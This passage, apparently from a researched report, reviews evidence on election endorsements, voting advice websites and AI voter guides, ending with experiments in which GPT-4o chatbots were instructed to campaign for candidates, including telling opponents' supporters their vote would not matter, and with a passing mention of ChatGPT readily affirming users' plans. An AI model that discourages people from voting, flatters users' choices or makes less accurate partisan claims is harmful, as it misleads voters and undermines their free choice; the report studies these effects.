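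Knight and Chiang calculated these figures for individual papers from a single number, 0.029, which they estimated from all papers in both elections. They had too few Denver Post readers to measure a 3-point jump directly. The uncertainty in the 0.029 estimate alone means the Denver Post's effect could be anywhere from 0.4 to 6 points. When they estimated the two elections separately, the number was 0.047 for 2004 but only 0.015 for 2000, which is not distinguishable from zero. The evidence that surprise matters therefore comes mostly from 2004, although the best-known examples come from 2000.

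The probabilities are also open to question. The model gives The Washington Post only a 54% chance of endorsing Gore, because the paper's readers and ownership did not strongly predict either choice, and so estimates that the endorsement moved 2.1% of its readers. But the paper had not endorsed a Republican for president since the 1950s, and a reader who knew that would have learned little from its support for Gore. Knight and Chiang got a similar result when they predicted endorsements from each paper's history instead, but that test left out papers that had always backed the same party, whose endorsements should matter least.

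The pattern still held among moderate voters alone, where the effect was almost twice as large. This helps to rule out the possibility that predictable papers have less influence merely because their readers have already made up their minds. If readers discount a paper's bias completely, a left-leaning paper helps Democrats a little each time it endorses one and hurts them a lot on the rare occasion when it endorses a Republican, so the effects balance out over time. A biased adviser can then inform voters without giving its side a lasting advantage, provided that voters know about the bias.

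### Oprah Winfrey and the 2008 primary

Voters in a primary can't use party labels to choose, because the candidates all belong to the same party. In the 2008 Democratic presidential primary, Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton also agreed on most policies. Oprah Winfrey endorsed Obama in May 2007. She had hosted a national talk show since 1986 without endorsing a candidate. In the twelve weeks after she picked *Anna Karenina* for her book club in 2004, the book's sales were 54 times what they were in the twelve weeks before.

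Surveys gave little indication of whether Oprah Winfrey's endorsement won Obama votes. In a Pew Research Center poll, 69% of respondents said it would not affect their own vote, while 60% thought it would help him. Garthwaite and Moore (2012), in *Can Celebrity Endorsements Affect Political Outcomes?*, looked at election results instead. They used the 2005 circulation of Winfrey's magazine in 2,610 counties to estimate where her fans lived, then tested whether Obama did better in those places than race, age, income, education and other county characteristics would predict.

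In states with primary elections, Obama's vote share was about 0.34 percentage points higher in counties with 10% more subscribers to Oprah Winfrey's magazine. From this, Garthwaite and Moore estimate that her endorsement brought him 1,015,559 votes, with a 95% confidence interval from about 420,000 to 1.6 million. His lead over Clinton in the states they covered was 278,966 votes. Sales of Winfrey's book club choices, a separate measure of her following, gave similar results.

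The main doubt is whether Oprah Winfrey's fans would have preferred Obama anyway. Garthwaite and Moore found no sign that counties with many subscribers to her magazine usually elected more liberal politicians. Counties where *Self*, a magazine with a similar readership, sold well were less favourable to Obama, so the typical reader of such magazines probably leaned towards Clinton. Donations can also be compared before and after the endorsement. In the three months after it, the number of people giving to Obama grew faster in counties in the top quarter for circulation than elsewhere, but donations to the Republicans John McCain and Mitt Romney showed no such difference.

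The most direct check was too imprecise to settle much. Magazine circulation did not predict Obama's vote in the 2004 Illinois primary for the US Senate, which took place before the endorsement. But Illinois has only 102 counties, and circulation did not clearly predict his vote there in 2008 either.

Another result of the study is a reason to be cautious about the estimate of a million votes. By the same method, Garthwaite and Moore estimate that Winfrey brought 2.2 million additional people to the polls, and they conclude that Obama's rivals gained votes too. It is hard to see why her endorsement of Obama would have led many people to vote for someone else. Magazine circulation may partly reflect something else about a county, such as how interested its residents were in that year's campaign. CBS News reported that Moore put less weight on the exact number of votes than on the relationship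 between circulation and Obama's support.

Garthwaite and Moore regard their estimate as an upper bound for celebrities, since few have a following as large as Winfrey's. Endorsements by George Clooney and Angelina Jolie did not help candidates, according to a 2010 North Carolina State University report that KQED cited in an article on the 2024 campaign. Endorsements also have less influence in general elections, because most voters already prefer one party. Garthwaite expected a possible endorsement by Taylor Swift in 2024 to work by exciting potential voters to turn out, according to Northwestern University.

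### Using an endorsement in reverse

Voters can learn from an endorsement without liking the endorser. In 1988 Californians faced five competing ballot measures on car insurance. The insurance industry sponsored Proposition 104, a no-fault scheme, and Proposition 106, which limited lawyers' fees. Trial lawyers backed Proposition 100, and a dissident insurer sponsored Proposition 101. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader supported Proposition 103, the only one to pass. The Los Angeles Times' *Voters Splitting Evenly on Nader's Prop. 103* reported at the time that the industry's $60 million campaign was the most expensive in the state's history.

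The measures were long and technical, and none belonged clearly to either party. In *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, Lupia (1994) asked voters what the measures would do and where the insurance industry stood on them. Among voters who knew little about the measures but knew the industry's position, support for each measure was within 2.5 percentage points of support among voters who knew both. Among voters who knew neither, the gap was 8 to 49 points, and it was widest on Proposition 103. A voter who wanted cheaper insurance could simply learn the insurers' position and vote against it.

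Lupia's quiz gave credit for boxes correctly left blank, so a person who guessed could pass as well informed. With a stricter score that ignores blanks and deducts points for wrong answers, the gap for voters who knew only the industry's position grows to between 3 and 8 points. For voters who knew neither, it is between 11 and 36 points. The cue still seems valuable, but it doesn't replace knowledge quite as well as it appeared to in the original results.

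More fundamentally, the cue wasn't randomly assigned, so voters who knew where the insurers stood may also have followed the campaign more closely or distrusted business more. Such differences are a serious possibility because voters who did well on the quiz but didn't know the industry's position were 6 to 26 points away from those who did well and knew it. Poorly informed voters who knew the position were much closer. Either the cue helped voters more than the facts did, or people who noticed what the insurers wanted already differed from other voters. The study also assumes that well-informed voters chose what was best for them, which a quiz can't establish.

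A field experiment with real candidates supports the idea that voters count an endorsement from a group they dislike against the candidate. Arceneaux and Kolodny, whose study Garthwaite and Moore summarise, arranged for Pennsylvania voters to hear that a liberal group had endorsed two Democrats running for the state legislature. Republicans who heard this became less likely to vote for the two Democrats. The endorsement lost the candidates some votes, but it probably helped those Republicans vote as they would have wanted.

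Such cues work only if enough groups take public positions and voters can find out who those groups are. In *Are the State's Voters Up to the Task?*, written during California's 2003 recall campaign, Lupia argued that endorsers must face enough competition, and that people vote more like informed citizens when they can easily see who is paying for a campaign. In 1988, insurers channelled money through groups that looked like consumer organisations, which made the most useful cue harder to find.

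### What endorsing costs the endorser

In October 2020 the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden over Donald Trump, mainly because of Trump's handling of the COVID-19 pandemic. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, tested the endorsement's effects on 4,260 Americans in the summer of 2021. A randomly chosen half read a summary of the endorsement, while the rest read about the journal's new visual design.

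*Nature*'s endorsement of Biden had no detectable effect on whether people thought he or Trump was better at handling the pandemic or using science, but it had a large effect on opinions of the journal. Among Trump supporters, belief that *Nature* was well informed fell by 0.85 standard deviations and belief that it was unbiased fell by 0.63. Among Biden supporters, these beliefs rose by only 0.11 and 0.05, and the second increase was not statistically significant.

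The loss of trust changed what people chose to read. While the Delta variant was spreading, Zhang offered all participants articles about how well vaccines worked against new variants. Among Trump supporters who read about the design, 37% asked for the article from *Nature*. The endorsement reduced this by 14 percentage points. Participants could also choose the Mayo Clinic or news websites, so the drop does not show that they went without information. When Zhang showed them a statement attributed to the journal, the endorsement had no measurable effect on their beliefs about climate change.

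Zhang also found a smaller loss of trust in American scientists generally, of 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations among Trump supporters. Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin (2024), in *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"*, reanalysed the data and confirmed the loss of trust in *Nature*, but found weaker evidence that it extended to scientists generally.

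Trump supporters lost more trust in *Nature* when its endorsement surprised them. Before showing the message, Zhang asked people how likely they thought it was that the journal had endorsed anyone. Trump supporters who had considered it very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure that it had. Surprise worked differently with American newspapers because readers expect a newspaper to endorse somebody, so they learn something about the candidate from an unexpected choice. Many people did not expect a scientific journal to take sides at all, and the endorsement changed their view of the journal. An AI assistant may also be valued for its neutrality, in which case endorsing a candidate would risk the same reaction.

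Zhang's experiment can't show how many votes the endorsement won or lost in 2020. It took place when Biden had been president for six months and most people had settled opinions of him and Trump. It also measured trust only minutes after participants saw a message that many Trump supporters might never have seen otherwise, and the loss of trust may have faded.

A newspaper can also lose subscribers by refusing to endorse, at least when it refuses late. On 25 October 2024, eleven days before the presidential election, The Washington Post announced that it would no longer endorse presidential candidates. Its editorial staff had already drafted an endorsement of Kamala Harris, and the paper's reporters wrote that its owner, Jeff Bezos, had made the decision. NPR reported that more than 200,000 people cancelled digital subscriptions within three days, about 8% of the paper's paid circulation.

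Bezos defended the decision by saying that presidential endorsements do not sway elections and make newspapers look biased. The evidence mostly supports him. A Post endorsement of Harris would have been one of the most predictable of the year, and *Nature*'s experience shows how much trust an endorser can lose. But readers already knew whom the paper had been about to support and who had stopped it, so many of them saw the silence as a favour to Trump. A rule announced a year earlier, before either party had a nominee, would have been harder to interpret that way. We can't tell from the cancellations whether anyone voted differently, only that subscribers were angry.

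### When endorsements change votes

The persuasion rate, which leaves out people who already agreed, makes the newspaper results easier to compare. The rates below are calculated as if every reader saw the endorsement. If only half saw it, the rate among those who did would be twice as high.

| Endorsement | Readers' support without it | Estimated gain | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four British papers for Labour, 1997 | 50% | 8.6 points | 17% |
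| The Denver Post for Gore, 2000 | 52% | 3.1 points | 6% |
| Chicago Sun-Times for Bush, 2000 | 33% | 2.7 points | 4% |
| The New York Times for Gore, 2000 | 75% | 0.5 points | 2% |

No comparable rate exists for Winfrey, because nobody knows how her fans would have voted without her endorsement. The million votes equal about 6% of her magazine's 16 million readers, but many people who didn't read the magazine also heard about the endorsement.

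The British rate is the highest partly because it includes weeks of coverage and because many Conservatives in Britain in 1997 were disappointed and looking for an alternative. It is also based on the fewest readers. Ladd and Lenz note that earlier studies of newspaper endorsements usually found effects of 1 to 5 points. That range is a better guide to the effect of an ordinary editorial. Researchers study unusual endorsements because only these stand out from everything else in a campaign, so the most famous results overstate what a typical endorser can do.

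Of the conditions that make an endorsement matter, surprise is the best supported. It fits the evidence from both The Sun's switch and American newspapers, which have different weaknesses. Credibility also matters, in the sense that it helps when voters know what the endorser wants. California's insurers had no credibility as friends of the consumer, but voters were sure what the industry wanted, so its position was among the most useful facts available. An endorser whose interests are unclear is much less useful to voters, however respectable it looks.

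Endorsements plausibly matter more when voters know little else, but the evidence for this is weaker. The results from the 1988 ballot measures and the 2008 primary fit the idea, since party labels didn't help voters choose in either. However, Ladd and Lenz found no evidence of a larger effect among voters who knew less about politics, although their sample was too small to rule one out. None of these studies covers elections for judges, school boards or county offices, where many voters know only the candidates' names. Endorsements could have their largest effects there, since voters have no prior opinion to weigh against the advice. But these voters may also know nothing about the endorser, in which case they can't tell whether to follow the recommendation or vote against it.

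## Trials of voting advice websites and AI voter guides

A voting advice application (VAA) ranks the parties by how well they match the voter's own answers to a fixed questionnaire, so voters can use it without knowing anything about an endorser. Garzia, Marschall and colleagues (2026) report in *Voting Advice Applications* that the Dutch StemWijzer had 6,500 users in 1998, its first year online, and more than 9 million in 2023. They add that more than 80 countries have now had at least one VAA.

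### From answers to a ranking

The developers first choose the questions. *Recommender Systems for Democracy* (Berdoz, Brunner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team behind Smartvote, Switzerland's main VAA, collected more than 1,500 proposals for the 2019 election from party and government websites, the media and the public. The team cut these to 75 questions and asked academics and selected users to check the draft. A useful question divides the parties, because one that they all answer the same way adds the same distance to each and can't affect the ranking.

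The developers then need the parties' positions. Smartvote gets them from the candidates, who fill in the questionnaire before it opens to the public. About 85% of candidates took part in 2023. Once the site is live, candidates can correct only clear errors in their answers. Other VAAs use experts to code each party's positions, and some let the parties place themselves and have experts check the answers.

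Finally, a formula compares each user with each party. Under the congruence formula, the weighted distances add up to a negative score, and the party whose score is closest to zero is the match. In this invented example, positions run from 1 to 11 and the user cares most about taxes.

| Issue | Voter | Weight | Party A | Party B | A's weighted distance | B's weighted distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
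| Taxes and spending | 8 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 5 × 1 = 5 | 5 × 4 = 20 |
| Immigration | 4 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 2 × 0 = 0 |
| Climate | 3 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 1 × 0 = 0 |
| Congruence | | | | | −16 | −20 |

Party A is the match, although Party B agrees exactly with the voter on two of the three issues. If the voter skips the weights, A scores −8 and B scores −4, so B becomes the match.

VAAs also differ in how they measure closeness, as Berdoz and colleagues' comparison shows.

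| VAA | Possible answers | Weights | Measure of closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| StemWijzer (Netherlands) | 3 | 0, 1, 2 | Number of identical answers |
| Wahl-O-Mat (Germany) | 3 | 0, 1, 2 | Sum of distances |
| Smartvote (Switzerland) | 4, 5 or 7 | 0, ½, 1, 2 | Straight-line distance, which squares each gap |

If only identical answers counted in the example, B would win even with the weights, by 3 points (from immigration and climate together) to 0.

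Smartvote publishes its formula and weights, though users have to look for the weights on a separate page. The American site iSideWith doesn't disclose its weights. When a site publishes its method, anyone can recalculate a recommendation and test what result a different formula would have produced.

### How design choices change the advice

Berdoz and colleagues recalculated Smartvote's 2023 recommendations under several formulas. The Centre party received 21.9% of the prominently displayed recommendations under Smartvote's formula and would have received 16.1% under StemWijzer's. Only 11% of users had named it as their preferred party.

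Squaring the gaps between voters' and candidates' answers favours moderate candidates. Smartvote scores "no", "rather no", "rather yes" and "yes" as 0, 25, 75 and 100. If half the voters answer "yes" to a question and half answer "no", a candidate who answers "yes" is 0 away from one half and 100 from the other, while a candidate who answers "rather yes" is 25 and 75 away. Both are 50 away on average, but the average squared gap is 5,000 for the firm candidate and 3,125 for the moderate one, who therefore tends to rank higher.

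A party could exploit this by telling its candidates to soften every answer. Berdoz and colleagues estimate that this would, on average, triple a party's share of the prominent recommendations under Smartvote's formula, but raise it by only 46% under a plain sum of distances. Voters would struggle to notice, since a candidate who answers "rather yes" instead of "yes" is hardly lying. The people who choose the questions could raise a party's share even more, by up to 261%, if they kept only the questions most favourable to it. These are worst cases, and Berdoz and colleagues don't claim that anyone has done either.

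Accuracy doesn't settle which formula is best. The party behind the top recommended list was the user's preferred party 41.0% of the time under Smartvote's formula, 41.8% under a sum of distances and 35.7% when only identical answers counted. The test also assumes that users already know which party suits them, but users who know that have little need for a voting advice application.

Even the numbers assigned to the answers can change a VAA's recommendations. *Hidden Distances* (Knudsen, Høst-Madsen and colleagues, 2026) examined the *Kandidattest*, a Danish VAA that matches voters with individual candidates. It treats "agree" and "strongly agree" as one step apart, but nobody knows whether voters see them that way. When the researchers doubled that gap, the top candidate changed for 37.7% of voters and the top party for 21.9%, even though the voters' answers stayed the same. Larger gaps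 helped moderates, while smaller gaps helped candidates with strong views.

The voters in this audit were simulated, because the *Kandidattest* keeps no record of its users' answers. Knudsen and colleagues created them by randomly altering the answers of real candidates. They also counted the appearance or disappearance of a tie for first place as a change, so some voters whose results changed could still have chosen the same candidate. The true figures may be lower, but there is little reason to think the problem would disappear with real users.

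An AI assistant that matches a user with a candidate also has to decide which issues to count, how to weigh them and how much worse a large disagreement is than a small one. It usually has no written formula, so nobody can audit it this way by changing one number.

### Who uses VAAs

Garzia and Ferreira da Silva compiled surveys on the use of voting advice applications (VAAs) from 15 democracies. Knudsen and colleagues report that in elections since 2020, use ranged from 20% of voters in Switzerland to 68% in Finland, both in 2023. A majority of voters said they had used a VAA in Belgium, Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden. Estimates vary by survey. *Do Voting Advice Applications Have Lasting Causal Effects?*, by Germann, Cioroianu and colleagues, puts recent use in Finland at only about a third. Both sets of figures show use rising over time.

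*Low education, high effects?* (Wurthmann, Hagemann and Marschall, 2024) reports that several studies have found users of voting advice websites to be mostly well educated and interested in politics. Their political preferences can also differ from those of other voters. Among Smartvote's users in 2023, 27.6% preferred the Social Democrats, who won 18.2% of the vote, and 9.8% preferred the right-wing Swiss People's Party, which won 27.9%. Voting advice websites therefore mostly reach people who would have informed themselves anyway, which makes the sites' effects hard to measure.

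### Turnout, vote choice and knowledge

Munzert and Ramirez Ruiz's *Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Voting Advice Applications* pooled 55 estimates from 22 studies with 73,673 participants. Users of these applications had 1.87 times the odds of voting that non-users had (95% confidence interval 1.50 to 2.33) and 1.44 times the odds of changing their vote (1.16 to 1.78). If 70% of non-users vote, an odds ratio of 1.87 means that 81% of users do, and a difference of 11 percentage points would be a very large effect for a few minutes on a website.

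Most of these estimates come from comparing people who chose to use a VAA with people who did not. In randomised experiments, the odds ratio was only 1.24 for turnout (0.90 to 1.72) and 1.04 for changing one's vote (0.87 to 1.25). Neither is clearly different from 1, the value for no effect. But each is based on only five estimates, and the turnout interval is wide. If 70% of non-users voted, it would be consistent with turnout of anywhere from 68% to 80% among users.

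Estimates of Smartvote's effects depend on the research method. Berdoz and colleagues cite an estimate by Germann and Gemenis that it brought 58,000 additional people to the polls in 2007, and a survey by Ladner and Pianzola in which 67% of users said it had influenced their vote. *Do Voting Advice Applications Change Political Behavior?* (2021) instead compared Swiss cantons that had Smartvote with those that did not yet have it, and found no effect on turnout. More voters split their ballots to pick individual candidates, but no party seemed to gain.

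The evidence that VAAs don't affect turnout is fairly consistent. The evidence that they don't change votes is weaker, because most experiments only counted how many people switched parties. Suppose the advice persuades five of 100 users to leave their party and five others to stay with a party they were about to leave. The VAA has changed ten votes, but the number of switchers is the same as it would have been without the advice.

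Another problem in many of the experiments was that the groups differed little in VAA use. Germann and colleagues describe a Swiss study in which 83% of the people urged to use a VAA did so, but so did 69% of the comparison group. Even if the VAA changed the votes of 10 users in every 100, the share of people whose votes changed would differ by only 1.4 percentage points between the two groups.

Germann and colleagues designed a trial to avoid both problems. Before the 2024 British general election, they sent half of their more than 3,000 participants to WhoGetsMyVote, a VAA with 25 policy questions. This group needed a code from the results page to finish the survey and get paid, so 99.7% completed the VAA. The other half answered the same 25 questions without seeing any results. The researchers therefore knew which party the VAA ranked first, or would have ranked first, for each person,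 and could test whether seeing the ranking raised support for that party.

| Effect on the top-ranked party | Right after use | Three days later | After the election |
|---|---|---|---|
| How close it seemed on policy (0–10 scale) | +1.2 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| Likelihood of ever voting for it (0–10 scale) | +0.6 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| Share intending to vote for it, or who did | +3.7 percentage points | +3.0 percentage points | +1.6 percentage points |

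The last figure, for actual votes, is not statistically significant. But among people who had no clear voting intention beforehand, the VAA raised the share who voted for their top-ranked party by 6.7 percentage points. It had practically no effect on the votes of people who had already decided. When the researchers counted switchers without considering the advice they had received, as earlier studies had done, they found no effect even among the undecided. This is good evidence that earlier studies found no effect on vote choice partly because of how they measured it.

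Britain's electoral system probably reduced the effect on votes, because supporters of small parties often vote tactically for a larger one. When Germann and colleagues replaced tactical voters' actual choices with the parties they said they preferred, the effect on choosing the top-ranked party rose from 1.6 to 3 percentage points and became statistically significant.

Ordinary users may pay less attention than paid participants. In a parallel experiment on the public version of WhoGetsMyVote, the researchers asked some of the 29,263 users they analysed about their party preferences before showing them the ranking and about turnout afterwards. The other users answered the turnout question before the ranking and the party question after it. Seeing the ranking raised the stated likelihood of voting for the top-ranked party by about half as much as in the paid trial. The researchers found no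 effect on turnout in either experiment.

Studies elsewhere broadly agree. *Do Voting Advice Applications Affect Party Preferences?* reports that, in field experiments in five European countries, users moved towards the parties recommended to them. For *Quality Not Quantity*, Frese, Hix and Lachat (2025) ran an experiment with 6,501 people in Germany, Italy and France during the 2024 European elections, and separately compared 10,535 users on either side of the threshold for a recommendation. Garzia and colleagues summarise the results as showing an effect on party choice but none on turnout.

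The trials also suggest that the seat shifts calculated in the Danish audit are too large. Knudsen and colleagues calculated that respacing the answer scale could shift between 4 and 13 of Denmark's 175 seats, which they call a loose upper bound. They assumed that the advice decides the votes of 45% of VAA users, the share of Danish users who said in a survey that they had followed it. But many of those people would have voted for the recommended party anyway. In the audit's most extreme case, 26% of users got a different top party. If being ranked first wins a party three extra votes per 100 users, as in Britain without tactical voting, this would move about 17,500 votes, or less than one seat. The British estimate may not fit Denmark, but 13 seats would be plausible only if that estimate were far too low.

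VAAs have a less certain effect on what people know about the parties. Munzert and Ramirez Ruiz found only four studies of this effect, of which three found gains and one found a small loss. Design may explain some of the difference. In a Belgian experiment that Garzia and colleagues describe, a standard VAA did not measurably improve young people's knowledge of party positions, but one written for their age group did. The British participants learned how close they were to each party, which is easier to remember than the parties' positions on 25 issues.

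### AI guides built for elections

A chatbot can explain an unfamiliar policy and answer follow-up questions, which a questionnaire can't. Developers of election chatbots usually restrict them to chosen documents. The program finds relevant passages, and the language model writes its answer from them. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, makes invented facts less likely but doesn't rule them out.

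Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes a test of an AI voter guide during the 2024 American campaign, using data from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan encyclopedia of elections. The experiment included 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. The comparison group used their preferred sources of election information, which is a demanding and realistic standard. People who used the AI guide reported a stronger intention to vote and less hostility towards the other party's supporters, and they chose candidates who agreed more closely with their policy preferences. They rated the guide as accurate, trustworthy and unbiased.

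The closer agreement is the most relevant result for voting advice, since it suggests that better information led people to candidates who suited them. But people could also have adjusted their policy views to fit a candidate, as Cohen's students did to fit their party. The turnout result is weaker evidence, because people often don't act on their intentions. In the British VAA trial, people with little interest in politics also reported a stronger intention to vote at first, but the effect soon disappeared.

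Semra Sevi of the University of Toronto and Donald Green and Yamil Velez of Columbia University built a chatbot for people whom ordinary voting advice websites tend to miss. They tested it in three experiments on nearly 2,900 Americans under 35 who did not identify with a party. The largest experiment involved 2,000 people shortly before the 2024 election. The chatbot asked users what issues mattered to them and drew its answers from party platforms, speeches and voter guides. Users' accuracy in identifying the parties' positions rose by about 13 percentage points on issues they cared about and 4 points on others, according to Macdonald (2026). The chatbot had little effect on which party they preferred or how they intended to vote.

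Sevi suggests that polarisation may have put these young people off both parties. Another possible reason is that the chatbot gave balanced information, whereas WhoGetsMyVote put one party at the top of a chart. If so, telling people which party fits them best changes votes more than describing the parties and leaving them to choose. But the two studies also differed in country, age group and number of parties, so testing this explanation would take an experiment that split one group of users, giving some a ranking and the others a balanced description.

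Ballot measures are a good further test because voters can't rely on party labels. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher (2025) randomly gave Californians either a chatbot that answered from the state's official voter guide or the ordinary digital version of the guide. Those with the chatbot did better on in-depth questions about the measures and were less overconfident. Less-informed participants also found it easier to get information with the chatbot. The chatbot had no clear effect on reported turnout or on which way people voted.

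Both groups had the same official information, so this experiment measures only the benefit of being able to ask questions. Giving both groups that information also made them less likely to vote differently. A chatbot might change more votes among people who would otherwise have read nothing, and most voters don't study the official guide on their own.

### Purpose-built guides and general assistants

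The results for these three AI guides give little reason to fear that a carefully sourced chatbot will push voters to one side. But the guides' developers designed them to be neutral and chose their sources, so the results can't show that a general assistant would be equally harmless. ChatGPT or Claude may answer from its training or from whatever a web search returns. The Ballotpedia guide's developers say they built a separate tool because general assistants can invent facts, show partisan bias and give out-of-date information.

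The participants also behaved differently from people who use a general assistant. Researchers recruited them and gave them an election guide, whereas people who open an assistant themselves may already favour a candidate, ask leading questions or press for a recommendation after a refusal. An assistant that affirms voters' plans as readily as ChatGPT did in the charity experiment would mostly confirm the choices they bring to it. A fixed questionnaire avoids this because the same answers always produce the same ranking.

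These differences could make a general assistant more or less influential than the guides. Audits of general chatbots used as VAAs can't settle which, because they measure only what the chatbots recommend. The Ballotpedia team's next project should allow a more direct comparison. The researchers plan to work with VoteMate, a nonprofit whose AI assistant works alongside a voter's actual ballot, to test how well the assistant informs people compared with other tools voters use. They will also compare its accuracy and neutrality with those of leading general models, and record which election questions each one will answer.

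## Experiments in which chatbots argue for a side

The developers of AI election guides try to keep their chatbots neutral, but other researchers have instructed chatbots to persuade people, to find out how much they could sway voters. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots campaign for candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland, and for both sides of a ballot measure in Massachusetts.

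### Three elections and a ballot measure

The American experiment ran from late August to early November 2024 with 2,306 people from online survey panels. Participants rated their preference on a scale from 0 (strongly for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly for Donald Trump). Half then picked the policy issue that mattered most to them, half picked the most important personal quality in a candidate, and everyone wrote a few sentences explaining their choice. Each participant then discussed these answers with a chatbot that had received them and was randomly assigned to argue for Harris or Trump. The conversation lasted three rounds, or about eight minutes.

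The chatbot ran on GPT-4o and could search the web. Its instructions were to be respectful and fact-based, tailor its case to the participant and answer objections. It also had to encourage its candidate's supporters to vote and discourage the opponent's supporters from voting, for example by arguing that a single vote would make no difference.

The main comparison in this experiment is between the two campaigning chatbots, because nobody talked to a neutral one. Afterward, people who had talked to the Trump chatbot were 2.9 points closer to Trump than those who had talked to the Harris chatbot (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.7). The gap was about 3.8 points when the conversation was about policy and 1.9 when it was about personality.

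Most of the movement came from people who started on the other side. The Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. These figures compare the same people before and after the conversation. Someone who starts near 100 has much more room to fall than to rise, so the figures may include some drift that the chatbot didn't cause. The 2.9-point gap between randomly assigned groups doesn't have this problem.

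In 2025 the researchers ran similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their national elections. The Canadian chatbots argued for Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre, and the Polish ones for Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki. The gap between the two sides' chatbots was about 10 points in each country, so each chatbot moved people about 5 points toward its candidate. The gap in the United States was 2.9 points, less than a third as large.

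Lin and his co-authors suggest that a few more facts made little difference because Americans had already heard so much about Trump and, to a lesser extent, Harris. The Massachusetts experiment fits this explanation, since few voters had heard much about its subject. In the week before the 2024 election, 501 people discussed Question 4, a proposal to legalise and regulate psychedelic drugs. Of the four experiments, only this one had a control group that heard no political argument. Instead, a chatbot tried to persuade that group that cats are better than dogs.

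Among strong opponents of the measure, those who talked to a chatbot arguing for it were 14.8 points more favourable afterwards than those who talked about cats. Among strong supporters, a chatbot arguing against it reduced support by 5.6 points. Everyone in between heard an argument for one side or the other, and support differed by 22.7 points between those who heard the case for the measure and those who heard the case against. The groups were small. There were only 99 strong opponents, so the true effect for them could be anywhere from 6 to 24 points. In the middle group, the argument also shifted views on legalising drugs in general by 8.9 points, but had no detectable effect on views about cannabis.

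### From points to stated votes

In *Nature*'s published reviews, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, one referee objected that small shifts in points may not change any votes. The researchers replied with results from a second question, which asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. The table shows the gaps between people who talked to the two sides' chatbots.

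| Election | Gap in preference (points) | Gap in stated votes (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2.9 | 3.1 for Harris, 2.2 for Trump |
| Canada, 2025 | 10.0 | 8.4 for Carney, 9.8 for Poilievre |
| Poland, 2025 (first round) | 9.9 | 9.5 for Trzaskowski, 6.3 for Nawrocki |

When the researchers asked Poles about a runoff between the two men, the gaps grew to 11.4 percentage points for Trzaskowski and 13.3 for Nawrocki. In the first round, someone who came to like one of them less could still choose a third candidate.

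Each figure again measures two chatbots arguing for opposite sides. In the United States, the Harris chatbot raised her share of stated votes by 2.1 percentage points compared with the same people's earlier answers, and the Trump chatbot raised his by 1.4. The British voting advice website WhoGetsMyVote raised stated support for its top-ranked party by 3.7 percentage points without arguing for any party. Britain has more parties to choose from, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that an assistant can have an effect of this size without campaigning.

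The American chatbots also raised the stated likelihood of voting by about 2.5 points among supporters of the candidate they argued for. Their attempts to dissuade the opposing candidate's supporters from voting had no detectable effect.

More than a month later, 84% of the American participants answered a follow-up survey. Lin and colleagues report that about a third of the original shift in preference remained. They calculated this by checking whether the people whose answers changed most right after the conversation were still furthest from their first answer at the follow-up. This method can count an error in the first answer as a lasting change. If a person's real preference is 70, but they first answer 60 by mistake and then 70 twice, the method counts a lasting change of 10 points that no chatbot caused. The calculation adjusts for each person's first answer, which reduces the problem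 but doesn't remove it.

Comparing the two randomly assigned groups directly avoids the problem. The remaining gap is then about a quarter of the original, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size. For stated votes, the gap for Harris was still 3.0 percentage points, but the gap for Trump had disappeared. The American data are therefore compatible with a lasting effect but can't establish one.

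### Taking away the facts

The first version of the study covered only the United States and Massachusetts. Its analysis of 27 rhetorical strategies found that chatbots were more persuasive when they were polite and offered evidence. A referee objected that this was only a correlation, and that results from one AI system might not apply to others. The researchers responded by running the Canadian and Polish experiments, which used several models and randomly varied the chatbots' instructions. The models were about equally persuasive.

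In both countries, some participants talked to a chatbot that had to persuade them without using facts. One compared Carney to a captain steering a ship through rough water and to a gardener tending the economy. Without facts, the gap between the two sides' chatbots fell from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 points in Poland.

Two other changes, which the researchers tested only in Poland, mattered less. Telling the chatbot to ignore the participant's own concerns reduced the gap by 1.6 points, and removing all advice on how to persuade reduced it by 1.8. Neither reduction is distinguishable from zero, although the data are consistent with a reduction of up to 6 points in either case. A referee had asked whether the chatbots were polite and factual only because they were instructed to be. Without the persuasion advice, they used much the same strategies but told fewer stories.

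However, the no-facts instructions also banned counterevidence, critical thinking and any form of reasoning, which one referee called "extremely lobotomizing". The experiment therefore shows that chatbots need some substance to persuade, but it can't separate the effect of facts from that of a coherent argument.

The chatbots had their largest effects on people who initially opposed the candidate they argued for, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that partisans ignore unwelcome evidence. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand also found that arguments still move people when their own party's leader disagrees. Berinsky and Rand co-wrote the chatbot study too, so independent replication would be valuable.

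### How accurate the arguments were

The researchers used a web-connected model from Perplexity to rate the accuracy of the chatbots' statements from 0 to 100. In the United States, statements supporting Trump scored 22.5 points lower on average than statements supporting Harris. The gap was about 35 points in the first message and shrank as the conversation went on. The researchers also had 12 other models write opening replies to some of the same participants, and every model's pro-Trump replies were less accurate than its pro-Harris replies. The chatbots for Poilievre and Nawrocki, the right-leaning candidates in Canada and Poland, were also less accurate than the chatbots for their opponents, but only by about 2 and 6 points respectively.

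Perplexity's ratings of 207 news articles agreed fairly well with those of professional fact-checkers. A balanced panel of 801 Democrats and Republicans also agreed, on average, with Perplexity's verdict on each of 80 sampled statements.

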